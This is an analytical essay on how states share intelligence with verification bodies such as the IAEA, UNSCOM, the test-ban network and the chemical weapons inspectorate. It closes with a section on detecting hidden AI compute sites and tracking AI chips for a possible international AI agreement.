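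The particles gave the IAEA a reason to investigate that did not depend on American or Israeli intelligence, but they could not show what the building had been. They might have come from fuel, from other work at the site, or from somewhere else. In a comment on the article by Jenkins, Yousry Abushady, a former head of section in the IAEA's safeguards department, called the reactor accusation false. Inspectors could probably have settled the question quickly if they had visited the building while it was intact.

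Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA at the time, blames Syria for the obstruction, with good reason, but does not discuss why his own government waited. Israel had a military reason to keep quiet before the raid, since a warning to the IAEA might have reached Damascus. That does not explain the seven months of silence after the raid, when Syria already knew that Israel had found the building and Syria was free to clear the site.

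An earlier tip might still have failed to get inspectors in, because Syria had not accepted the Additional Protocol. Syria later said that the reactor site and the three others were military and closed them to the IAEA, although the agency's lawyers replied that Syria's safeguards agreement made no exception for military sites. In January 2010 Schulte urged the IAEA to demand a special inspection, arguing that even a refusal would be useful because the Board could report it to the Security Council. The same argument applied in 2007, when a refusal would have kept inspectors away from a standing reactor and been much harder to explain.

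### When does a state keep another state's secret?

States sometimes keep quiet about violations they oppose. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) uses a formal model and declassified American documents to explain when this happens. The model has three states: a violator, an onlooker that doesn't know about the violation, and an enforcer that does and wants both of the others to obey the rules.

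Publicizing a violation can lead other states to break the rules too. They may feel threatened by the violator and want the same weapon for protection, or they may conclude that cheating is common and less disgraceful than they had thought. The enforcer therefore has to judge whether exposure would make the violator stop and, if not, whether other states would copy it.

Suppose the enforcer gains 10 points for each state that complies and loses 1 point for the trouble and risk of hiding a violation. If exposure would make the violator stop, both states comply and the enforcer gets 20 points by going public. If the violator would carry on but the onlooker would not copy it, the enforcer gets 10 points by going public and 9 by staying silent. Silence is better only if the violator would carry on and the onlooker would copy it, in which case the enforcer gets 9 points by staying silent and none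 by going public.

Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 cases of secret nuclear programmes from the late 1960s onwards. They found that the United States had concealed what it knew in five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each, American officials thought they could not stop the programme and that other states might react by seeking weapons. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's programme that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

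The United States publicised the other eight: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, and Iraq after 1990. It did not expect to stop Brazil, but it saw little danger that Brazil's neighbours would respond by building a bomb. It expected to stop South Korea, which depended on American troops, trade and loans. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

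Carnegie and Carson reject the simpler explanation that Washington kept quiet to protect its friends, because India and Iraq were not American allies, and relations with Pakistan and South Africa varied while the silence continued. They also reject the idea that officials kept quiet to avoid looking powerless, because the United States publicised Brazil's and Argentina's programmes without expecting to stop either. These are good arguments, but friendship still seems to explain part of the Pakistani case, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge.

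But their definition of publicity is broad enough to include private briefings to other governments and authorised leaks. In the South Korean case, American officials quietly consulted countries that might sell Seoul nuclear equipment and leaked the story to newspapers. Many other governments would have learned about the programme only from the press, if at all, so even a "publicised" violation could leave most of a treaty's members poorly informed.

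The model also implies that selective silence can damage an agreement, because states can no longer rely on the absence of accusations as evidence of compliance. Suppose again that 5 percent of states are cheating and that the enforcer detects 80 percent of the cheats. If it always announces what it finds, an unaccused state has only about a 1 percent chance of cheating. If it hides half of what it finds, the chance is about 3 percent, and if it hides everything, the chance stays at 5 percent. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation might hide less, because many states take part in its work. That helps only if the organisation finds violations itself or if the states that find them pass the information on.

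Carnegie and Carson left out Syria because the United States knew no more about the reactor than other states did, and Iran because the case was still open. Six years before their article appeared, Iran's case provided a good example of the opposite tactic, publicising intelligence without letting anyone check it.

### The graph leaked in 2012

In late November 2012 the Associated Press (AP) published an apparently Iranian graph with calculations of a nuclear weapon's explosive yield. The AP reported that officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had leaked the graph to support their case that the programme must be stopped. The headline said the graph suggested that Iran was working on a bomb.

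Hibbs thought that the graph could not support that claim, because outsiders knew too little about it. From his conversations, he concluded that the IAEA had probably seen it already and had debated whether it was genuine. Amano, by then the Director General, would neither confirm nor deny this. Hibbs thinks Amano was right not to comment, but his silence meant that the public had the accusation without the IAEA's opinion of it. A supplier that is unhappy with the agency's vetting, or expects the agency to reject its material, can give the material to a newspaper instead.

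People in Vienna speculated that Israeli or Western officials had leaked the graph to prevent negotiations with Iran. Nobody proved this. A few days later, Iran's ambassador told the Board that Western countries were using his country's case to bring in "intelligence-driven safeguards" and pry into the security of developing states. Russia was making similar complaints. Its governor on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, said at a 2014 IAEA symposium that the agency should disclose the origin of any information it used, apart from its own inspection data, and defend it in open discussion. Such a rule would make false accusations riskier, but it would also expose informants, and many states would probably stop supplying intelligence.

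### The inspectors' ears in Iraq

Intelligence can also flow from an inspectorate to its members. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq hid what it could, so the inspectors began eavesdropping on those responsible. A *Washington Post* report of January 1999, reproduced by Klevnas, said inspectors had secretly installed equipment in Iraq that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces. The United States monitored these messages on and off for nearly three years.

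At first UNSCOM seems to have been in charge of the eavesdropping programme. Rolf Ekeus, its head until 1997, said that UN inspectors ran and controlled it. Scott Ritter, an American former UNSCOM inspector, agreed, but said that this changed in 1998. In a press report on the Global Policy Forum website, he said that the United States pressed British and Israeli intelligence to stop helping and took over the eavesdropping that April, with the approval of UNSCOM's new head, Richard Butler. By July the system was largely automatic, and Americans could listen remotely.

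The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that a device used in 1998 sent its recordings by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of the material back to UNSCOM. UNSCOM had taken the political risk of bugging a UN member state, but the United States decided how much of the material UNSCOM received.

Butler denied that UNSCOM had facilitated spying. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their work. This defence has some merit, because if the forces that guarded Saddam also helped to hide his weapons, anyone listening for news of the weapons would inevitably learn about his security. But it would be stronger if UNSCOM had kept control of the recordings and could have discarded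 what it did not need.

The by-product defence does not cover a second operation, which the *Washington Post* revealed on 2 March 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the United States ran it without UNSCOM's knowledge to gather information unrelated to banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted a White House spokesman who said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but refused to comment on whether it had acted without the inspectors' knowledge. Butler, Ekeus and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, denied knowing of such an operation.

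An inspectorate can help intelligence services even if nobody uses it to plant listening devices. When it investigates a tip, the state that supplied the tip learns from its response whether the source was reliable. Rauf and Kelley, the former IAEA officials whom Jenkins quotes, warn that the agency must not become a "feedback loop" of this kind. Such feedback would be hard to prevent completely, because a supplier that sits on the agency's Board reads the inspectors' reports.

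Vest and Madsen (1999) argue that the spying revelations finally ended UNSCOM, and that the United States had wanted information for future bombing. The dates suggest a more limited effect. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the main revelations came in January and March 1999. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years and might have kept it out anyway, but the revelations gave Iraq a much better argument for doing so and made it harder for other governments to insist on UNSCOM's return.

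In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes UNMOVIC as closer to the rest of the UN system, whereas UNSCOM had drawn much of its staff and money from the big Western countries. In Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*, Ekeus said that the new mandate put more emphasis on monitoring and less on finding old weapons. Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC inspectors until November 2002. For almost four years nobody could visit a suspect factory or ask for the paperwork on a rocket, and the CIA reached its conclusion about the tubes during this time.

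## Does an inspectorate reduce the advantage of states with strong intelligence?

Iraq had no weapons inspectors in the country between the end of 1998 and late 2002, so governments without their own satellites or spies had to learn about its weapons mainly from governments with such sources. Once inspectors returned, these governments could read the inspectors' reports. An inspectorate therefore helps governments with little intelligence of their own, but it depends on tips from a few well-informed states, which may gain even more from the arrangement.

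Acton argues that intelligence agencies and inspectorates have complementary strengths. Acton considers intelligence sharing risky for both but critical to verification, and wants it to become more common and less controversial. This argument is mainly about catching cheats, and it doesn't settle which states benefit most. Israel presumably believed its own information about the warehouse at Turquzabad, so it learned less from the inspectors' samples than a government with no sources in Tehran did. But the samples also made Israel's accusation believable to governments that would never have taken Israel's word for it.

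### Why states keep evidence of cheating to themselves

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to expose violations but stay silent for fear of revealing their sources and methods. They argue that an international organisation can help by keeping secrets, whereas most scholars had valued such organisations for spreading information.

*Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, sets out the reasoning in more detail and extends the argument to trade, investment and war crimes. A state that proves a rival's guilt gains politically, which they call an incrimination benefit. But a rival that learns how it was caught can change its codes or arrest the informant, which they call an adaptation cost. In 1962 the United States showed the world photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won a great deal of support. A CIA memo the following year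 complained that American intelligence had revealed so much that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Disclosing intelligence sometimes does a state little harm, because the rival may already know about the satellite that collected it or may lack the money to move its factory underground. When disclosure would do more harm, a state might publish its conclusions without the evidence, but other governments then have nothing to check and good reason to suspect manipulation. It might instead show the evidence only to close allies. Carnegie and Carson point out that the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a nuclear programme, but also needs the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

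One solution is for an organisation to receive the evidence privately, have its own experts test it, and tell everyone else what they concluded. Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault. For this to work, the organisation must be able to keep the evidence secret, and other states must believe that its experts are competent and fair.

An inspectorate does not have to be leak-proof for states to share intelligence with it. Suppose a state gains 10 points from exposing a rival but loses 15 if it loses the source. Publishing the evidence would leave it 5 points worse off, so it stays silent. If other governments find the IAEA's word only 60 percent as persuasive as the full evidence, going to the IAEA is worth 6 points. With a 10 percent chance of a leak, the expected loss is 1.5 points, so the state shares. It stops sharing once the chance of a leak passes 40 percent.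 One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation assumed a few states known for hacking could read some of its files, but kept using the organisation anyway.

A leak to the accused state is far worse than a leak to a bystander, though, because the accused state will adapt to what it learns. If Iran did obtain the IAEA's confidential papers, as the agency says, states that supply intelligence to the agency have to worry that the accused state will read it.

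### Did better secrecy lead to more sharing?

Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on the IAEA, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In their book, they describe comparing each organisation before and after it adopted a system for protecting secrets.

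The finding about sharing is plausible, and it fits what Blix told the Board in 1993 about the information his staff were already receiving. That secrecy was the cause is less certain. The end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible, as Carnegie and Carson say, but it also changed what the United States wanted to share and with whom. The discovery of Iraq's programme gave every supplier a new reason to help. Sharing is also hard to measure, because a successful secret briefing leaves little public trace. The documents that Carnegie and Carson published with their data come from the IAEA and collections such as the CIA's online reading room and the US National Archives, so they probably show American behaviour much better than French or Israeli behaviour.

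The second finding, about facilities, needs even more care. During the 1990s inspectors began taking environmental samples, the Board approved the Additional Protocol, and South Africa gave up its bombs. Any of these could have reduced the number of suspected facilities even without any intelligence sharing. One way to separate the causes is to compare the suppliers' rivals with their friends, because the theory predicts that better secrecy will mainly produce more tips about rivals. In a hypothetical case where suspected facilities fell from 20 to 10 among rivals and from 10 to 8 among friends, a 20 percent decline like the friends' would have left rivals with 16, so better secrecy could explain at most six of the ten-facility drop. Sanctions, which also fall mainly on rivals, might account for some of those six.

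One reason to take the decline more seriously is that more intelligence sharing should, if anything, have made people suspect more facilities, at least at first. The count fell anyway, which is better evidence than if sharing could not have affected it, unless the states concerned had become better at hiding.

### What suppliers gain

However well an organisation protects the intelligence it receives, states decide what to share. Carnegie and Carson expect a state to report its rivals and to protect its friends and itself, and they describe the resulting influence as a subtle form of power. An informed state can influence what the organisation investigates through what it shares, without bribing or threatening anyone, and nobody else can easily tell what it has held back. The organisation may be "amply supplied about some episodes and starved in others".

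Selective reporting of intelligence makes exposure unequal even when every tip is true. In a hypothetical case, ten states are cheating, of which five are rivals of the main intelligence suppliers and five are friends. The suppliers detect four cheats in each group but report only the rivals. The IAEA investigates the four tips and confirms them all. It has accused no state falsely, and an audit of its work would find no bias. Yet a rival that cheats has an 80 percent chance of exposure, and a friend has none. If inspectors could also find one cheat in five on their own, the chances would be 84 percent for rivals and 20 percent for friends. The gap would still be large, but friends would have some reason to worry.

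Hibbs lists Egypt and South Korea, both close to the United States, among the countries that the IAEA learned had concealed some of their nuclear work. The agency's Board has reported six countries for non-compliance, and neither is among them. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the violations differed in scale and South Korea cooperated once the IAEA began asking questions. But a government outside the Western alliances could still reasonably wonder how many similar cases it never heard about.

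Carnegie and Carson reply that an organisation can have a reputation for judging fairly even if some states supply much more information than others. They are right, which is why the inspectors' findings at Turquzabad persuaded people who distrusted Israel. But their reply covers only how inspectors judge a case, and doesn't address how the case reached them.

Funding the IAEA may add to the influence of states that supply it with intelligence. Rauf, the former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan that the United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and also makes voluntary contributions, while Russia and China pay much less. He also said that American nuclear weapons laboratories had financed some of the work behind the IAEA's newer methods.

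### "Intelligence-driven" safeguards

Those newer methods set off the longest argument about intelligence at the IAEA. The agency once planned inspections facility by facility. It gradually moved to its "state-level concept", which considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and tailors inspections to them. A country with a single research reactor and no way to make fuel has fewer routes to a bomb than one with an enrichment plant, so inspectors have reason to look for different things in each.

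Hibbs thinks the IAEA explained this badly. It introduced one label after another, including "information-driven safeguards", which Russian diplomats turned into "intelligence-driven". It also told members that each country's regime would be unique but not negotiable. In September 2012 members asked for an explanation, and according to Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, the Director General's report the next year met a "decidedly vitriolic response". Some states used the occasion to question measures in place since the early 1990s. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that governments asked whether the investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods the agency would later use everywhere. Russia in particular asked whether third-party information would make safeguards biased.

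Hibbs notes that even Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons and a large intelligence service, was surprised when the United States revealed the secret enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009. Russia also disliked how the IAEA had handled the information that a former Soviet weapons scientist had worked in Iran. According to Hibbs, Russia's underlying worry was interference, because the United States and its allies could use bad information adopted by the IAEA as cover to act against Russia's friends.

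Developing countries had raised a similar objection in 1991. According to Maslov and Ustinov, the Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN, feared that the IAEA would become another Interpol, relying on information from national services, and would legitimise spying that violated their sovereignty. The group also argued that Iraq's cheating was no reason to distrust other countries, and that the countries that had sold Iraq its equipment shared the blame. Two decades later, Iran claimed to speak for the non-aligned states when it repeated Russia's charge. That claim was self-serving, but the concern wasn't limited to governments with something to hide. An IAEA (2014) record of the General Conference shows that Brazil proposed its own addition to that year's safeguards resolution.

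Even if the IAEA's staff are honest and most intelligence is accurate, a fair-minded critic could object that all states accept the same legal duties, but the chance that anyone enforces them depends on whether a powerful intelligence service is interested. A state accused by a tip may never see the tip or learn who sent it, and the governments judging that state may not see it either. If the agency also has discretion to tailor inspections, a supplier's interests could influence the result at that stage too. The forgeries about Niger show what can go wrong, but the objection does not depend on intelligence being forged.

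### The IAEA's answer

The IAEA replied in August 2014, after six technical meetings with member states, that the state-level concept created no new rights or obligations. When it tailors inspections, it may consider only six factors, including the type of safeguards agreement, the country's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. Staff apply the same procedures to all states with the same type of agreement. By the time of its reply, the agency had written tailored approaches for 53 states, and it finished updating them in 2016, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

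The agency said it had found that some of the third-party information it received lacked credibility. It always begins by raising the matter with the state concerned, and it resolves most cases at that stage. It also said that the information states give it about themselves includes some 700,000 entries a year in their nuclear accounts. By comparison, it receives about 150 reports a year of attempts to buy nuclear equipment that the seller's country turned down.

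This answers the charge that the IAEA relies on intelligence day to day, but it does not fully answer the charge about tailoring. The six factors don't include a supplier's suspicions, but they do include cooperation, which the IAEA defines partly by how readily a state answers questions. Some of those questions come from tips, so a state that refuses to answer them can get more inspections for being uncooperative, even though no rule mentions intelligence. That may be justified, since a guilty state would also refuse, but the agency's paper does not discuss it.

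Russia's proposed remedy has changed over time. Jenkins records that in 2014 Russia's governor on the Board wanted the IAEA to disclose the origin of any outside information. Maslov and Ustinov make a milder request, that the agency use such information to plan inspections or draw conclusions only if it is willing to defend it in an open discussion. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Mikhail Kondratenkov, a Russian delegate, mentioned only the drawing of conclusions, not the planning of inspections. He also called the state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the Board had received a full report and made a decision.

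If suppliers stopped sharing because inspectors had to name their sources, the United States and Russia would still know what their own services had found, so the rule would hurt the least informed governments most. If inspectors could not plan a visit based on a tip they were unable to defend in public, they could seldom make the first visit, which is how they get evidence they can defend. A rule that applied only to conclusions would do much less harm. The IAEA could have publicly defended its uranium findings at Turquzabad and Varamin with its own samples and commercial imagery, but it would have struggled to defend its claims about neutron initiators.

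Western governments have rejected the version of the rule that covers planning as well as conclusions. According to Maslov and Ustinov, these governments called it micromanagement, and an American official accused Russia of trying to undermine the IAEA's ability to weigh all the evidence. The official had a point about Russia's motives, but a rule limited to conclusions deserves to be considered separately, because it would push the agency to distinguish what it has confirmed itself from what it only finds credible.

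Rauf and Kelley, the two former IAEA officials, prefer to copy the procedures of other treaties. An accuser would take its evidence to the organisation's head, who would pass it to a council of member states, where the accused could respond. This would be much fairer to the accused. It would also reveal which state supplied the evidence, so a state with a vulnerable informant would probably not come forward.

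Another proposal is to give the inspectorate its own intelligence capability so that it depends less on states' intelligence. A Washington Institute publication argued for doing this at the IAEA, but expected resistance from governments wary of mixing espionage with safeguards and from intelligence officials worried about their sources. Carnegie and Carson think states rarely agree to such arrangements, partly because those with good intelligence would give up an advantage. There have been attempts under other treaties to reduce this dependence without using spies.

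### Sensors that report to everyone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 comes closest to shared collection. It provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, most of which are already running. Different stations detect tremors in the ground, sound waves in the oceans or the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. They send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which gives every member access to the raw and processed data. A country with no seismographs can therefore examine the same seismic readings from the network as the United States. Under the treaty, the member states rather than the centre decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

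The network has performed well. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the very small first one in 2006. In 2013 a station in Japan picked up radioactive xenon 55 days after an explosion, which helped confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

States can still turn off the stations they host. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian stations temporarily stopped sending data. Kondratenkov said in 2026 that Russia had completed its part of the network, the second largest of any country, but that the whole system was operating only in "test mode" until the treaty enters into force. The treaty has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

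A member may base a request for an on-site inspection on the network's data, on intelligence from national technical means (NTM), or on both. China tried to exclude NTM during the negotiations, but the final text allows it if the state collected the information in line with international law, including respect for sovereignty. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must then vote for the inspection, so even a state with excellent satellites has to persuade a majority.

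A dispute in 2026 showed the limits of equal access. In February the United States accused China of having carried out a small secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. He later explained that it had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart, but that these data alone could not establish the cause. The network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of conventional explosive or more, and these events were far below that. Other governments knew that something had shaken the ground, but to judge what it was, they had to choose between the American accusation and the Chinese denial. Nobody could inspect the site because the treaty was not in force.

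The network works well because a nuclear explosion sends waves and gases across borders. There is no obvious way to build a similar network for most of what the IAEA looks for, such as workshops making centrifuge parts, which send no such signals abroad.

### A right to inspect that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses the inequality at a later stage. A challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless the 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Three-quarters of all council members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

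This default greatly helps a state with few allies. If a third of the council supported an inspection, a third opposed it and the rest abstained, a chemical inspection would go ahead but a test ban inspection would not. The inspectors' final report also goes to every member, including those that had not suspected a violation.

Nevertheless, no state has ever requested one. The requesting state has to explain what its suspicion rests on, which brings back the fear of exposing sources. It may also expect the accused to retaliate with a request of its own. The host can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to give them access to the site. Added to the minimum 12 hours' warning before they land, this gives a guilty host five days to clean up.

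Suppose a government is 80 percent sure a site is hiding a violation, and that inspectors would have an even chance of finding proof of one after a five-day clean-up. They would find proof 40 percent of the time. The other 60 percent of the time they would find nothing, and the accuser would look foolish or malicious. Two-thirds of the sites where they found nothing would still be hiding a violation, but the accuser would have trouble explaining this to the press.

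Britain faced a choice of this kind in 2018, after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain accused Russia but did not request a challenge inspection there. It invited the convention's inspectorate to take its own samples in Salisbury, and the inspectorate confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not establish who had made it. This was safer than a challenge inspection in Russia because Britain knew the evidence was in Salisbury.

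Every state has the same right to request an inspection, but no state, whether its intelligence is strong or weak, has obtained one this way. The right may have deterred some cheating, although nobody can measure that. Even if requests were common, a state with no intelligence would still need to identify a site to inspect.

### France's satellite agency

In 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union had a near monopoly on spy satellites, and many other governments resented it. To address this, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed to the UN General Assembly that year an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would check compliance with arms control agreements and monitor crises on behalf of all states.

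A group of UN experts reported in 1981 that an international satellite monitoring agency was technically feasible. The agency could begin by analysing pictures from other countries' satellites, then build ground stations to receive the images directly, and finally launch its own satellites. The experts estimated that even with its own satellites, the agency would cost well under 1 percent of the world's annual arms spending. The two superpowers did not support the proposal, and without them the agency was never created.

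They had an obvious interest in keeping their advantage, but it would also have been difficult to settle who decided where to point the cameras. If any member could order a picture of any place, a government could use the agency to prepare an attack on its neighbour. Requiring a council to approve each request would have let powerful members and their friends try to block it. In the first stage, the agency would also have depended on the states whose monopoly it was supposed to break. European countries later set up a similar but smaller agency, now the EU Satellite Centre in Spain, which analyses images for governments that already trust one another.

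### Buying the pictures

Private companies eventually provided much of what France had wanted. The first commercial satellite able to show objects a metre across was launched in 1999, and the best now show objects about 30 centimetres across. By 2014 the IAEA had contracts with about 20 image suppliers. In 2021 researchers at an American institute used commercial images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen. The US government had presumably seen them already, but now any government could view images of them online.

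Commercial satellite pictures also ease the problem that Carnegie and Carson describe. A government can show the IAEA or the press a company's picture of a suspicious site and keep its own sharper one secret. The accused state then learns nothing about the government's spy satellites, and other governments can buy a second picture to check the first.

Checking a known site costs much less than searching a country for one, so a small state can afford to test someone else's accusation but probably can't afford to find the site itself. At an illustrative price of $15 per square kilometre, an image of a 25-square-kilometre site would cost $375. Imaging a country of a million square kilometres once would cost $15 million, and doing so monthly would cost $180 million a year, excluding analysts' pay.

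The companies' home governments can also restrict who gets the images. In October 2001 the United States bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan, so nobody else could get them while it was bombing the country. A 1996 American law bars American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign competitors. For more than 20 years regulators set the limit at two metres, then relaxed it to 40 centimetres in 2020. During those two decades it was easier to buy a detailed image of an Iranian nuclear site than of an Israeli one.

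In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a government portal for commercial images, including those of the American company Maxar, while it was pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. It restored access within days, after talks in Saudi Arabia. The suspension covered images that Washington had bought, so Ukraine could still turn to other suppliers, and it could already use a Finnish company's radar satellite. A state that buys from companies in several countries is much harder to cut off from images than one that relies on a single government to provide them. Few states without good intelligence have made such arrangements in advance, and these states would be most likely to lose American images during a dispute with the United States.

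### Scoring the arrangements

The table shows how far each arrangement narrows the gap between states with strong and weak intelligence, compared with a treaty in which every state relies on its own intelligence. The scores are judgements, and those for the test ban's inspections and the French agency show how far the plans would have narrowed the gap if states had put them into effect.

| Arrangement | What a state can collect | What it is shown | Whether it can start an inspection | Whether it has a say in the verdict |
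|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA using members' intelligence | Some: inspectors collect samples and images for everyone | Some: findings, but seldom the original intelligence | Little: a state can send a tip, but the agency decides | Some: a vote while on the 35-member Board |
| Test ban network | Large for explosions above the detection limit, little below it | Large for network data, none for other states' NTM | Some: any member can ask, but needs 30 of 51 votes | Some: each state can judge the same network data |
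| Chemical challenge inspections | None | Some: every member gets the final report | Large on paper, none so far in practice | Some: council members vote, others can comment |
| French satellite agency | Large for anything visible from above | Large, if every member received the pictures | None | Little: better-informed judgement, but no vote |
| Commercial imagery | Some: good for checking a known site, poor for searching | Some: a state can test pictures that others publish | None | Little: better-informed judgement, but no vote |

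The last column has no high scores because a vote is worth less to a state that can't check the evidence. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, from the University of Duisburg-Essen, explains that IAEA staff make a technical assessment and the Board then decides on non-compliance, which can be a political process. In June 2020 the Board voted on whether to call on Iran to open two sites, its first vote on a safeguards resolution in almost ten years, according to Maslov and Ustinov. Russia and China, which have strong intelligence services, voted against. Azerbaijan, India, Mongolia, Niger, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand abstained. India and Pakistan also have capable services, and several of the seven had diplomatic reasons to avoid taking sides. But abstaining was also reasonable for Mongolia or Niger because they had no means of checking the evidence, and inspectors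 didn't get into either site until two months later.

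## What intelligence would an AI agreement need, and which states have it?

Governments such as Mongolia's and Niger's could at least wait for the inspectors' samples from Iran, but an AI agreement might give them less evidence. To judge whether another state was complying, they would want to know where its AI chips are, what the chips are computing and what its researchers are trying to invent. Only the chips take up much space and electricity, so evidence about the rest would mostly have to come from intercepts, computer break-ins and human sources.

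### What shows from outside as a site shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small an AI site would have to be for outsiders to miss it. They compared sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. Each H100-equivalent uses about a kilowatt, so the largest site draws about 100 megawatts and the smallest about 100 kilowatts.

Nearly all the electricity a computing site uses turns into heat, so cooling equipment is the best clue in satellite images. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1 megawatt, operators tend to use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels. A 100-kilowatt site fits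 in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioning found in 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

A site too small for a satellite to notice may also have too few chips to do much training. The table shows what a satellite could notice at each site and how long the site would need for a training run, assuming its chips ran at half their theoretical speed.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite could notice | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
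|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a small building | 8 months | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 6 years | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 64 years | 8 months |

How much satellites can contribute depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a site the size of a shipping container could complete a run of that size in eight months. If the limit were 10²⁶, a violator who wanted results within a year would need a site close to the size that satellites usually find.

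That size, about 10 megawatts, is somewhat uncertain because it comes mainly from one test, in which Joshua Clymer had a program sort satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test shows little about sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

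Their estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They describe this uncertainty as large.

Electricity records are an imperfect substitute for pictures, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified draw power at a steady rate day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low, but analysts could work through a list of that size. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. If a program screened a million of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent, somebody would have to check 10,000 innocent buildings.

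A foreign government would also need the power company's cooperation to get the records. Drones and aircraft need access to the airspace. Instruments that detect vibration or noise must already be near the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Satellites don't need anyone's permission, so states that own good ones can start looking on their own. Other states must buy images, and the seller's government may be able to block the sales.

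No method that works from outside can detect clusters anywhere near as small as the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as two home car chargers.

### Following the chips

Epoch AI has tried to locate the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites that house 15 percent of 20.2 million frontier chips. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would presumably find more.

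Epoch AI did much better at tracing owners, linking 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

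This bound is not very comforting, because a million chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are, since a company with half a million chips may keep them in a dozen countries. Small errors in the total matter a great deal if the limit is low. An error of one percent in 20.2 million is 202,000 chips, enough for more than 12,000 clusters of 16.

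*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still recommends tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, states would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Tracking is feasible because so few companies make the chips and what goes into them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

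Some unexpected states could therefore contribute evidence. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could supply production and sales records with details that no satellite could collect. But the records would show little about what a buyer does with the chips, and that first search would still be necessary.

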